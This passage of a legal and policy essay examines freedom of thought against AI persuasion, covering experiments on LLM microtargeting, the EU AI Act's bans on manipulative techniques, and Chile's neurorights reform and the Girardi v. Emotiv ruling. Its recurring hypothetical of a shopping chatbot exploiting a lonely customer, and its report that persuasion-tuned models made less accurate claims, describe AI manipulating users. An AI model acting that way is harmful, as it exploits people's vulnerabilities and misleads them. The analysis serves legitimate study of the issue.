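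Other scholars have tried to single out the worst cases. Ligthart discusses a chapter by Keese and Leiser that would limit violations to online manipulation that undermines a person's mental autonomy in a sufficiently "global" way. Keese and Leiser consider how well the influence is hidden, how vulnerable and poorly informed the victim is, how important the affected thoughts are, and how often and for how long the influence continues. Istace instead requires an intentional act that bypasses, distorts or disarms the abilities a person needs for mental autonomy. He suggests absolute protection where this profoundly affects fundamental interests, such as by interfering with someone's political opinions or sexual orientation. Influencing the man's decision to join a shopping club would probably not be a violation under either test.

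Ligthart proposes looking at what the influencer does as well as at the effect on the victim. International law already contains absolute bans on slavery and servitude, which treat the exploitation of a person as an attack on human dignity. Exploiting someone's mental vulnerabilities might, in severe cases, deserve the same treatment. To identify those cases he borrows three conditions that Marija Jovanovic developed for modern slavery:

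1. The exploiter abuses a vulnerability to gain control over the victim.
2. The exploiter makes an excessive gain at the victim's expense.
3. The exploitation continues over a period of time.

The shop plausibly abused a vulnerability, because it used the man's loneliness to steer his choices, but a £15 fee for a club he enjoys is not an excessive gain. Ligthart's clearest example of excessive gain is an addictive game or social media service that earns high profits while damaging its users' mental health and finances. He contrasts this with technology that plays on people's weaknesses to help them stop smoking. If the assistant kept the man talking every night for a year while he ran up debts, the shop would be much more like the addictive game.

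This approach treats consent very differently than Shaheed's does. When states negotiated the Covenant, they refused to limit the ban on servitude to "involuntary" servitude, because nobody should be able to contract himself into bondage. By analogy, a customer's agreement to personalised offers would not excuse severe exploitation of his mind, however well the shop had informed him.

Ligthart raises several objections to his own proposal. International law does not clearly define exploitation. Deciding whether a gain is excessive means balancing one side's benefits against the other's losses, which an absolute right is supposed to rule out. His requirement of sustained action would also exclude secretly giving someone a single dose of a drug that makes them fall in love, which many people would call an obvious violation. He suggests that a longer duration might make an interference worse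 without being necessary for a violation.

The comparison with slavery also sets a very high threshold for a violation. Slavery involves control that amounts to possession, and a man who can cancel his membership is not under such control. The proposal is most convincing for extreme cases, such as technology that could implant an opinion or take over someone's decisions. It would leave most commercial persuasion, probably including the shop's original pitch, to qualified rights and consumer law.

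### Do profiles make persuasion stronger?

Whether personalised persuasion threatens freedom of thought depends partly on whether it works. Early fears centred on Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and offered to target voters by personality. McCarthy-Jones reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that such microtargeting probably had a small effect on political views. He thought it was likely to affect turnout more, which could decide a close election.

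In five early experiments in the United States and India, biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. Shaheed cites them as evidence that search engines may be able to change people's thoughts. The experiments tested the effect of the order of results, but not whether using a profile of each voter made the influence stronger.

Shaheed also cites a study of 3.7 million people that did use inferred traits. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used Facebook likes to find users who were probably introverted or extraverted, among other traits, and showed them advertisements designed for one type or the other. Matching advertisements produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases. Few people bought anything, however, and one campaign for beauty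 products that reached about 3.1 million users led to 390 purchases. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users within each group saw which advertisement, so users who saw matching advertisements may have differed in other ways from those who saw mismatched ones.

According to Shaheed, Spain's Constitutional Court held that political microtargeting threatened "ideological freedom", which scholars interpret as a mixture of freedom of thought and freedom of opinion. Spain's Ombudsman had argued that the practice could "modulate, or even manipulate, political opinions". The court did not wait for stronger evidence of this effect, which shows that a court can object to the collection and use of political profiles without first establishing how many votes they change.

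Language models made it possible to write a different message for each person, and experiments have since tested whether this makes the messages more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a study with 8,587 participants, in which GPT-4 used people's demographic and political details to tailor some of its messages about political issues but not others. The messages were persuasive overall, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the others.

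In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in live debates. They assigned 900 people in the United States to debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants stated how far they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

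With the personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its side by 81.2 per cent compared with a human opponent who had no such details. If the two would otherwise be equally likely to win, odds of 1 to 1 become 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4 per cent:

1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) ≈ 0.644

Without the details, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from human opponents. Humans who received the details gained no significant advantage from them. This suggests GPT-4 made better use of the information, but the estimated increase in odds is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 26 to about 161 per cent.

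The largest test found that personalisation added little to persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Some models received information about the person they were talking to. This personalisation increased the change in attitudes by less than one percentage point on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The most effective strategies filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate.

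| Experiment | Setting | What personalisation added |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Single written messages, 8,587 people | No significant benefit |
| Salvi and colleagues | Live debates, 900 people | A large but imprecisely measured benefit |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Political conversations, 76,977 people | Less than one percentage point |

The UK experiments are the better guide to political persuasion in general because of their size and range. Personal details may still help in some settings, such as a structured debate. Participants in all three experiments supplied information about themselves, whereas a shop has to infer it, and a profile that contains errors would usually help less. But even a chatbot without a profile can respond to what someone says during the conversation, so the comparisons do not measure the full effect of adapting to the user.

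Loneliness could matter more than age or party membership when the product is companionship, but these three experiments cannot establish this because they tested political persuasion, not sales pitches aimed at lonely people. They do suggest that a rule aimed only at inferred profiles would miss much of what makes a chatbot persuasive. A system that overwhelms someone with inaccurate claims may affect their thinking more than one that knows their personality.

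### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems outright, alongside other practices such as social scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(a), all of which have to apply:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
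3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

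The European Commission published guidelines on the practices prohibited by the EU AI Act in February 2025. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and words hidden beneath other sounds. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. The ban can cover manipulative techniques that a person notices but cannot resist. Deceptive techniques undermine a person's free choice in ways the person does not notice or cannot resist. A chatbot that produces false information by mistake does not violate the ban if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

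The shop could not escape the ban just by saying it never meant to manipulate anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the effect on behaviour can be enough, unless that effect was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent it. This matters for systems that learn from sales figures, because they could develop a warm tone towards lonely customers without any employee choosing it.

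The shop's better defence is that its pitch was lawful persuasion. The law firm Wiggin summarises the considerations in the European Commission's guidelines as transparency, whether the design undermines autonomy, compliance with other laws and the user's consent. These overlap with Shaheed's factors. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative under the guidelines. A music service may even detect its users' moods and recommend songs to match, provided it avoids exposing them to too much depressing music.

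Harm is the hardest condition to satisfy. It can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, the relevant factors are its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether small effects accumulate. A club membership that the man can cancel next month would almost certainly not qualify. Large debts or a serious decline in his mental health might, if they were plausibly linked to the assistant's techniques.

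### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of material distortion and significant harm. The guidelines' examples include a toy that keeps children interested by encouraging increasingly risky challenges, a system that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers, and an algorithm that directs advertisements for predatory loans at people in low-income postcodes.

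Loneliness is not on the list. The man is neither a child nor elderly, and a quiet week in a new city is probably not the kind of social or economic situation that the provision covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Article 5(1)(a) can apply to the exploitation of other vulnerabilities, but a regulator has to prove that the system used a manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique. Yildirim-Vranckaert criticises laws that focus on vulnerable groups, because detailed profiles can be used to exploit almost anyone's sensitivities. The shopping assistant is an example, because it responds to a temporary feeling rather than to membership of a group.

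In *Playing with the Brain*, Chaudhuri (2025) argues that Article 5(1)(a) expresses the absolute protection of thought in European human rights law. He points out that the ban has no general exception for consent, only one for medical treatment with explicit consent. Consent may still help a company show that its persuasion was lawful, but it does not excuse a technique that meets all the conditions of the ban.

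The harm threshold counts against this reading. An absolute right to freedom of thought would protect people from impermissible alteration of their thoughts even if it did them no other harm, whereas the AI Act permits manipulation that causes no significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of profiling for political targeting, which could significantly affect citizens without significantly harming them. Secretly manipulating someone's political convictions would be one of the strongest candidates for a violation of freedom of thought, yet it might not violate Article 5(1)(a).

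Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines are meant to guide the authorities that enforce the bans as well as the companies that must comply. The Act's penalty rules took effect in August 2025, and a company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To fine the shop, an authority would need records showing how the assistant's messages changed after it estimated that the man was lonely.

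## What did Chile add to its constitution?

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, adding two sentences to the article on life and integrity. The senators behind the change promoted it as the beginning of neurorights, rights that specifically protect the brain, neural data and mental life from technology. The added text doesn't use that word, and Chilean lawyers disagree about whether the reform gave anyone a right they did not already have.

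### From two articles to two bills

The idea goes back to two articles from 2017. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty would let people decide whether to use neurotechnology, and psychological continuity would protect their sense of identity from changes they had not agreed to. Later that year, the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues published an article in *Nature* for the Morningside Group, which brought together neuroscientists, ethicists and AI researchers. The article's four priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, the augmentation of mental abilities, and bias.

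The *Nature* article had more influence in Chile. In a critical editorial on the reform, Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák trace the reasoning behind it to this one brief text. Yuste had spoken at the Congreso del Futuro, a science conference that Chile's Senate organises. Guido Girardi, a doctor who was then a senator, began working with him in 2019, according to Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*. On 7 October 2020 Girardi and four other senators introduced two bills. One would amend the constitution, and the other, Boletín 13.828-19, would set out detailed rules. (A boletín is the number that Congress gives a bill.)

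The official legislative history, Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), records that Girardi warned the Senate that Facebook and Google could already predict and even change people's behaviour using the data people generate. He thought neurotechnology went much further because it could read the brain directly, which he called "the last frontier". The senators therefore knew about inference from behavioural data, but they designed their reform mainly for devices that connect directly to the nervous system.

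### The five rights and the first draft

In the explanatory part of the constitutional bill, the senators listed five new human rights, which they credited to the Morningside Group.

| Right in the 2020 proposal | Its place in the final text |
|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Partly there, as a duty to safeguard information from the brain |
| Personal identity and autonomy | Not named, but arguably part of psychic integrity |
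| Free will and self-determination | Not named, but arguably part of psychic integrity |
| Fair access to cognitive augmentation | Absent |
| Protection from biased algorithms and automated decisions | Absent |

The missing right on algorithms would have mattered most for ordinary AI systems. The senators' examples included software that selects job applicants, which works without a brain device.

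The five rights appeared only in the explanation, never in the clause that Congress was to adopt, although Belisario and colleagues write that the senators had wanted to put all five into the constitution. The clause first stated that physical and psychic integrity allows people to enjoy their identity and freedom. It then barred any authority or individual from using "any technological mechanism" to increase, diminish or disturb this integrity without due consent. Only a statute could limit the right or set the conditions for consent. Yuste told the Senate committee that "psychic integrity" would sum up privacy, freedom, consent, dignity and identity, and that the statute would develop each of them.

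This first draft was broader than the final text in that it applied to companies as well as the state, whether or not a brain device was involved. A shop whose chatbot exploited a customer's loneliness might have breached it, if a judge accepted that the messages had disturbed the customer's psychic integrity. But the draft gave weaker protection against mental-state inference, since reading a person's brain activity does not obviously increase, diminish or disturb anything.

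### How Congress rewrote the clause

In January 2021 President Sebastián Piñera proposed replacing the draft with a general statement that science and technology should serve people and respect their integrity. His version did not mention the brain. Girardi proposed a right to "cerebral inviolability", under which others could access or record a person's neural activity, or intervene in it, only if a statute allowed this and the person or their representative consented. He also wanted to add mental privacy and neural data to the constitution's separate guarantee of privacy. A third amendment, from Senator Juan Antonio Coloma, concerned changes caused by medical interventions.

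The science ministry and the senators' advisers merged the three proposals. Girardi later told the Senate that the Morningside Group had written the whole reform, but the wording he presented came largely from this compromise.

The Senate approved the reform in principle on 16 December 2020 by 37 votes to none, and approved the new wording on 21 April 2021 by 39 to none. A constitutional change of this kind needed the votes of two thirds of the 43 senators, or 29. In the Chamber of Deputies, Belisario and colleagues report a vote in principle of 143 to none, with one abstention. A joint committee of both chambers then considered the text, and Senado de Chile's *Sesión 76ª* (2021) lists its report on the agenda for 21 September. The Chamber gave final approval that month with 121 votes in favour and five abstentions, according to Marca Chile's *Chile passes law to protect “neuro-rights” or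 brain rights* (2021).

### Law 21.383, phrase by phrase

Chile's official gazette, the Diario Oficial, published the reform as Law 21.383 (*Ley Núm. 21.383*) on 25 October 2021. The law adds a paragraph to Article 19(1) of the constitution, which already protected life and physical and psychic integrity.

Suppose a call centre in Santiago makes its staff wear headbands that record electrical activity in the brain. Software uses the recordings to give each person a stress score, and one of the operators objects.

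The paragraph begins with the principle that scientific and technological development "shall be at the service of people". A judge could use this principle to interpret other provisions, but it is too general to settle whether the call centre may use the headbands.

Scientific and technological development must also respect "life and physical and psychic integrity". Psychic integrity is the Chilean term for mental integrity, which the constitution already protected before 2021. Few lawyers would have denied that this right applied to technology, but the new wording makes it explicit.

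The next sentence requires a statute to regulate the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using science and technology on people. It covers more than neurotechnology, so Congress could rely on it to regulate an AI system that works only from chat messages. The version that the Senate approved in April did not include the word "restrictions".

The statute must "especially" safeguard brain activity "as well as the information derived from it". This requirement is the newest part of the paragraph and covers the headband's recordings and, on the most natural reading, the stress score. It is worded as a duty, whereas the April version only directed Congress to tend towards safeguarding brain activity.

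The paragraph does not mention thought or make the protection absolute. It provides for a statute to set conditions for using technology on people, so the protection resembles a qualified right more than the forum internum of Article 18 of the Covenant.

### A right or an instruction to Congress?

The part about the brain is an instruction to the legislature. Diego Izquierdo, the science minister's chief of staff, told the Senate committee that the text "mandates" the legislature to regulate matters that do not belong in a constitution. Belisario and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and deny that the reform created a specific new human right.

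The senators said they put the clause in Article 19(1) partly because people can defend the rights there through the *recurso de protección*, a fast claim brought before a court of appeal. The operator could therefore claim that the headband threatens her psychic integrity and ask the judges to read that right in light of the new clause, though she could hardly ask them to write the missing statute. Chile's Supreme Court relied on Article 19(1) in *Girardi v. Emotiv* before Congress had passed any such law.

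The reform is best read as an instruction to Congress that also strengthens an existing enforceable right. Judges will determine how much it strengthens that right, because the added paragraph does not specify what anyone may do with a brain recording.

The committee also discussed whether the clause belonged with the right to privacy, in Article 19(4). The lawyer Ciro Colombara argued that reading someone's thoughts invades their privacy, but that making them think or want something attacks their integrity and free will. He considered integrity the wider idea, though he admitted this was debatable. Lorena Donoso, a professor of law and technology, opposed adding the word "mental" to the text. She feared that judges might then apply it only to neurorights, and she wanted it to protect people from technology in general.

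### The bill that was meant to follow

A bill, Boletín 13.828-19, would supply the detailed rules. It would amend the laws on patients' rights and on scientific research with human beings, according to *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383*, a University of Chile thesis. The bill defines neurorights as new human rights that protect people's privacy and their mental and psychic integrity, "both conscious and unconscious", from abusive use of neurotechnologies. It also defines brain-computer interfaces.

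The bill's model for consent comes from medicine. Yuste contrasted the weak consent people give by clicking through an app's terms with the free and informed consent that doctors must obtain. He explained that ordinary consumer law would otherwise govern the sale of brain-computer devices in Chile, but the bill would treat them as medical devices. Girardi compared neural data to organs, saying that nobody would be able to trade in the data and that using the technology would require a medical reason. On that description, the call centre probably could not use its headbands at all.

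Critics object most to the bill's prohibitions, which, according to Belisario and colleagues, would prevent the use of neurotechnology on patients who cannot consent.

The bill was still not law in late 2026. Belisario and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be revived because the president had not renewed its "urgency", the procedure a Chilean government uses to make Congress prioritize a bill. But their article was accepted in July 2025, before a committee of the Chamber of Deputies held hearings on the bill in April 2026.

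In July 2026 the Chamber of Deputies' committee on the future and science approved in principle three bills to protect children online. CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026) reports that the bills would apply the constitutional protection of brain activity to minors who use digital platforms. Social media companies do not usually measure their users' brain activity, so the bills would extend the clause well beyond the devices that Girardi described in 2021.

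### The case for acting early

Supporters wanted rules in place before neurotechnology became a large industry. Senator Carolina Goic pointed out that Congress had failed for years to pass adequate rules on personal data and was left following the market. Girardi expected the same to happen with brain devices, because companies resist limits on a product they already sell and users do not want to give it up.

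Yuste acknowledged in 2020 that no neurotechnology product then on sale worried him. Supporters of the reform thought this made it a good time to act. Belisario and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt the reform, because lawmakers without evidence of actual harm cannot tell which conduct to prohibit. They would prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision and officials adjust the rules as they learn. Guidelines are easier to correct than a constitution, but a later government could also abandon them more easily.

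The senators also hoped the reform would influence other countries. Yuste compared it to Chile's food labels, which other countries had copied, and expected manufacturers to adapt their products to the new rules. That depended on the implementing bill, because the constitution requires special care for brain data but does not specify what kind of consent form to use.

Their third reason, that the clause would give people a constitutional basis for claims, has held up better. Chile was about to write a new constitution when the Senate debated the reform, and some senators hoped mainly to influence that process. Voters rejected both drafts, in 2022 and 2023, so the 2021 paragraph is still in force and claimants can cite it.

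### Did Chile already have these rights?

The most common criticism is that the reform was redundant. Article 19(1) already protected psychic integrity, and Article 19(4) protected privacy and personal data. Belisario and colleagues also point to Chile's laws on biomedical research, informed consent in health care and sensitive personal data, and to the human rights treaties it has ratified. In their view, a new threat does not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They think courts should apply existing rights to new technology, and that a second rule on the same subject may only confuse the courts.

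Senator Francisco Huenchumilla made a similar objection during the first Senate debate. He pointed out that the constitution already protected psychic integrity, and said that courts in the United States and Colombia adapt existing provisions to new times. He asked the committee to consult professors of constitutional law, then voted in favour. Belisario and colleagues see the nearly unanimous votes as a sign that Congress never examined the proposal properly. The committee did hear a constitutional law professor before it settled on the new wording, but most witnesses in its first round of hearings were scientists and university administrators.

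Belisario and colleagues quote a related complaint from Bublitz, who values what neuroscientists contribute but warns that expertise in neuroscience is not expertise in regulation.

In response to the charge of redundancy, the senators argued that rights have often developed by becoming more specific. Lawyers first worked out a modern right to privacy in the 1890s, and in 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court used older principles to derive a right to control information about oneself. Chile added the protection of personal data to Article 19(4) in 2018, even though that provision already covered private life. The objection that older rights already implied the 2021 reform would also apply to the 2018 change.

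This is a fair reply, but data protection comes with a statute that sets out companies' obligations. The operator with the headband could have made much the same claim about her integrity in 2020, before the reform. The reform added a duty on Congress to protect brain information, and the criticism that the reform is redundant grows stronger the longer Congress leaves that duty unfulfilled.

### Protecting the brain or the person

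The philosopher Pablo López-Silva accuses supporters of neurorights of a mereological fallacy, which means attributing to a part what is true only of the whole. For example, it is the person who feels afraid or makes a free choice, not the brain. Belisario and colleagues agree and add that rights belong to people, not to their organs. López Silva and Madrid (2022) likewise describe the reform as protecting people specifically in their "cerebral" dimension.

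This criticism goes too far when applied to the enacted text. The paragraph requires technology to serve people and mentions the brain only as something that deserves special care. A law can protect part of someone's life, such as their home or letters, without claiming that the person consists of it. The senators also wrote that by "brain" they meant a person's mental potential as well as the physical organ.

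The criticism is more convincing as a warning about what a focus on the brain leaves out. If the call centre replaced the headbands with software that estimated stress from voices, the operators would lose much the same privacy, but it would be much harder to argue that the new score was "derived from" brain activity.

### Patients who cannot consent

The most practical objection is to the implementing bill. Belisario and colleagues cite a warning by Ruiz and colleagues that the bill would stop doctors from using brain-computer interfaces with patients who cannot consent. These devices may be the only way for some of these patients to communicate with their families.

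The broad definition of neurotechnology makes the problem worse. It could include electroconvulsive therapy and deep brain stimulation, which doctors use for severe psychiatric and neurological illness, and brain monitoring during anaesthesia and surgery. A patient who arrives at hospital after a stroke may be unable to consent. Strict rules could also prevent research on the conditions that take away a person's ability to consent.

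María Teresa Muñoz, of the Universidad Católica del Maule, had raised the issue at the committee's early hearings in 2020, when she asked about people with intellectual disabilities. She also saw the opposite problem, since the first draft seemed to permit any disturbance of a person's integrity if the person agreed to it. López-Silva later asked what the law should do if someone gives informed consent to a change in their brain and suffers severe psychological harm as a result.

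Yuste replied to Muñoz that a statute would regulate consent on the medical model, consistent with patients' rights. That reply does not help much if the statute itself contains the prohibition. Congress could solve most of the problem by adding an exception for emergencies and letting a representative consent, as Girardi's amendment of January 2021 would have done. The objection is therefore a good reason to rewrite the bill, but it does not count against the constitutional paragraph, which contains no rule on consent.

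### Other countries

Chile's example spread quickly in Latin America, mostly as proposals. Parlatino (2023), the regional parliament, drafted a model law on neurorights that cites Chile as a pioneer. In Mexico, *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2024) proposed a general law on neurorights. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul amended its constitution in 2023. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024.

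Argentina's bill *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025) would protect mental privacy and "cognitive freedom" by regulating technologies that can record, decode, interpret, stimulate or alter neural signals. It would probably not cover an employer that inferred mental states from chat messages instead.

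## What did Chile's Supreme Court decide, and does Chilean law cover inference from behaviour?

On 9 August 2023, in *Girardi v. Emotiv* (Rol 105.065-2023), Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a San Francisco company that sells brain-recording headsets, to delete Guido Girardi's brain data. Girardi, a former senator who had helped write Chile's reform, was the first person to test it before the Court. Commentators often call the ruling the world's first neurorights judgment. The Court did not discuss freedom of thought, and it had no reason to consider software that estimates people's moods from what they write.

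### The headset and the free licence

Emotiv's Insight is a wireless headband with sensors that record the brain's electrical activity. It collects data about the wearer's gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. Girardi bought one from the company's website and received it on 21 March 2022. To use it, he opened an account in Emotiv's data cloud and accepted the terms and conditions. He then installed a program called Emotiv Launcher and accepted them again.

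He chose the free licence instead of the paid "PRO" version, so he could record his brain activity but could not export the recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud.

Girardi brought a *recurso de protección*, a fast-track constitutional claim. He argued that hackers might steal his brain data, that someone might link anonymised recordings back to him, and that companies might sell the data or use them for surveillance or other purposes he had not agreed to. He also accused Emotiv of breaking Law 19.628, Chile's 1999 data protection law, which requires companies to handle personal data with due care and lets people have their data deleted or blocked. He said Emotiv kept users' brain data for scientific and historical research even after they had closed their accounts.

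Girardi relied on four guarantees in Article 19 of the constitution: physical and psychic integrity (number 1), private life and personal data (number 4), freedom of conscience (number 6) and property (number 24). Freedom of conscience is the closest of these to freedom of thought, and his reliance on it gave the judges a chance to explain how it applies to brain data. He asked the court to order Emotiv to change its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling Insight in Chile until it had done so, and delete his data immediately.

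### Emotiv's defence and the appeal court

Emotiv replied that Insight was a non-invasive headset for field research and self-tracking, and was not sold as a medical device. It said Girardi had expressly consented to the processing of his personal and brain data. It called the risks he listed hypothetical and said that any online service handling personal data faced them.

Emotiv said that it complied with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is stricter than the Chilean law, and that it stored identifying details separately from other data. It said users could withdraw their consent at any time, but Girardi had not asked to do so or answered the company's emails. It also said that it used only anonymised data for research. Law 19.628 treats data that nobody can link to an identifiable person as statistics, which fall outside its scope.

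The Court of Appeals of Santiago asked Chile's public health institute, the ISP, whether the Insight headset needed its authorisation. The institute said it did not, and the health ministry agreed. The customs service said the headset needed an import certificate and that it had found none.

On 24 May 2023, before the case reached the Supreme Court, the appeal court rejected Girardi's claim. According to Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”*, the court treated the dispute mainly as one about a sale and the buyer's consent at each stage. It considered the constitutional right involved to be control over one's personal data, and found that Emotiv's policies complied with Law 19.628. A *recurso de protección* requires a concrete threat to a particular person, and the court found that Girardi had described only abstract threats. It still ordered Emotiv to delete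 his data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to.

### What the Supreme Court held

The Supreme Court removed the appeal court's legal reasoning and began its own with the 2021 paragraph on brain activity, which it called a "direct mandate of protection". It also cited international texts on science and human rights. But it answered Emotiv's argument about anonymised data with an older statute, Law 20.120, which regulates scientific research on human beings.

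Article 11 of that law requires prior, express, free and informed consent. Participants must learn the purpose, benefits and risks of the research, and any alternative procedures, and sign a record of their consent. The Court held that Emotiv had not obtained this consent. The company needed each person's specific consent to the research before it could treat anonymised recordings as statistics and use them freely. A customer does not tacitly give that consent by accepting a device's terms.

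The Court reasoned that brain activity used to be entirely private and that only medical professionals dealt with it. It concluded that the competent authority should examine technology like the headset before anyone sells or uses it in Chile.

On this basis the Court found violations of Article 19(1), on integrity, and Article 19(4), on privacy. It did not rule on freedom of conscience or property. It ordered the health institute and the customs authority to evaluate Insight under their existing powers, and ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset. It did not order the company to rewrite its privacy policy or suspend sales.

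In the passage that finds the violation, the Court refers to the sale of Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. This makes the case a weaker precedent on mental privacy, because a company with those approvals could argue that it does not apply. Accounts of the judgment differ on what the violation was, and Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* describes it at one point as the storage of Girardi's data.

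### The health institute's answer

The institute evaluated Emotiv's Insight headset in 2024. Stanford Law School explains that the institute based its evaluation on the product's intended use, not on whether it recorded brain activity. Emotiv offered Insight for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary jurisdiction, and it issued a formal resolution on 31 May 2024.

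Before the judgment, the institute had also told the appeal court that no authorisation was necessary, but the judges disagreed. Some commentary obscures this. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024) write that a report from the health authority confirmed that Emotiv was selling Insight without all the relevant authorisations.

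The Supreme Court had found a violation partly because no health authority had examined the headset, but the institute it chose to do so then decided that examining it was not its responsibility. The pending neurorights bill would classify brain-computer devices as medical devices, but the institute had to apply existing rules. A company that makes no medical claims can therefore sell a similar headset without the institute's approval. Girardi's data have been deleted, but the case did not give other Chilean users a regulator.

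### Could data protection law have decided the case?

Pino Pino argues that *Girardi* is not a neurorights case. Belisario and colleagues explain how the Court could have decided it without the 2021 reform. Girardi asked Emotiv to delete information about him, and data protection law already gave him that right. The Court could have considered whether brain recordings are personal data, whether they are sensitive, and whether Emotiv had respected Girardi's right to have them deleted, but it answered none of these questions.

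Belisario and colleagues also object to the Court's use of the research statute, which requires detailed consent and ethical oversight. The Court did not explain how a company that sells headsets to the public should comply. It also did not identify a legal basis for making the health institute approve products that the institute did not consider medical.

Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues reply that ordinary data law does not protect brain data well enough. It applies only when data can identify someone, which brain recordings usually cannot do outside carefully controlled experiments. But as technology improves, recordings that are anonymous today may become identifiable and may reveal things that nobody can read in them now. They add that data law deals with separate pieces of data and does too little to cover what can be inferred from them. They therefore propose special treatment for brain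 data, as some lawyers do for genetic data.

Their reply is strongest on anonymised research data. If the Court had applied only Law 19.628, Emotiv could have argued that these data were statistics and that the law did not cover them. The Court avoided that argument by requiring consent to the research. But it took the requirement from Law 20.120, which predates the reform by 15 years, so the requirement does not show that Chile needed a new constitutional paragraph.

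Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues also concede that the Court could have interpreted existing law to treat brain data as sensitive. The critics are right that data protection law was enough for the recordings in Girardi's own account, which Emotiv could link to him. The appeal court had ordered those recordings deleted even though it rejected his claim.

Belisario and colleagues also describe the case as a *mise en scène*, staged to lend legitimacy to the pending neurorights bill. They do not see the plaintiff, Girardi, as a vulnerable consumer, because he was a doctor and experienced politician who bought a sophisticated product and accepted its risks. But test cases are a normal way to clarify the law, and a claimant's motives do not make his legal argument wrong. The objection helps explain why the judges had so little evidence of actual harm. Girardi had used the headset as instructed and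 then complained about what might happen to his data.

Some of the published praise comes from Girardi and his lawyers. It is a good guide to what they wanted from the case, but not to how much the judgment changed the law. The essay collection *Kamanau Defensa Neuroderechos* (2024) has a wider range of contributors, including the law professor Lorena Donoso, who wrote about brain data and the protection of personal data.

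### One mood score from two sources

Suppose a woman in Valparaíso uses a wellbeing app that rates her mood at 30 out of 100. The company stores the score and passes it to an insurer, whose software rejects her application for life insurance. The app could have produced the score in either of two ways:

- (a) She wears a headset for ten minutes, and the app analyses her brain activity.
- (b) She types messages to the app's chatbot about work and sleep, and a language model estimates her mood.

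The score, the company and the lost insurance are the same in both cases. The 2021 paragraph plainly covers the recording in (a). It should also cover the score, because its reference to derived information would add nothing if it protected only the raw signal.

Stanford Law School is more cautious about whether the law covers scores. Insight produces performance ratings, detects facial expressions and lets users give "mental commands", but the judges in *Girardi* dealt with stored recordings and did not specify how the law applies to these outputs. The more steps a company takes between the signal and the output, the easier it is to deny that the output counts as brain information. A mood score computed directly from ten minutes of recording should count. If the insurer combined that score with her age and postcode to put her in a "high risk" group, it would be harder to decide whether that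 label counts.

### Does the chat score derive from brain activity?

A lawyer for the woman could argue that it does, because she uses her brain to type her messages and the score is based on them, so the score also comes from brain activity. The Spanish text refers to information *proveniente de* ("coming from") brain activity and does not mention a device.

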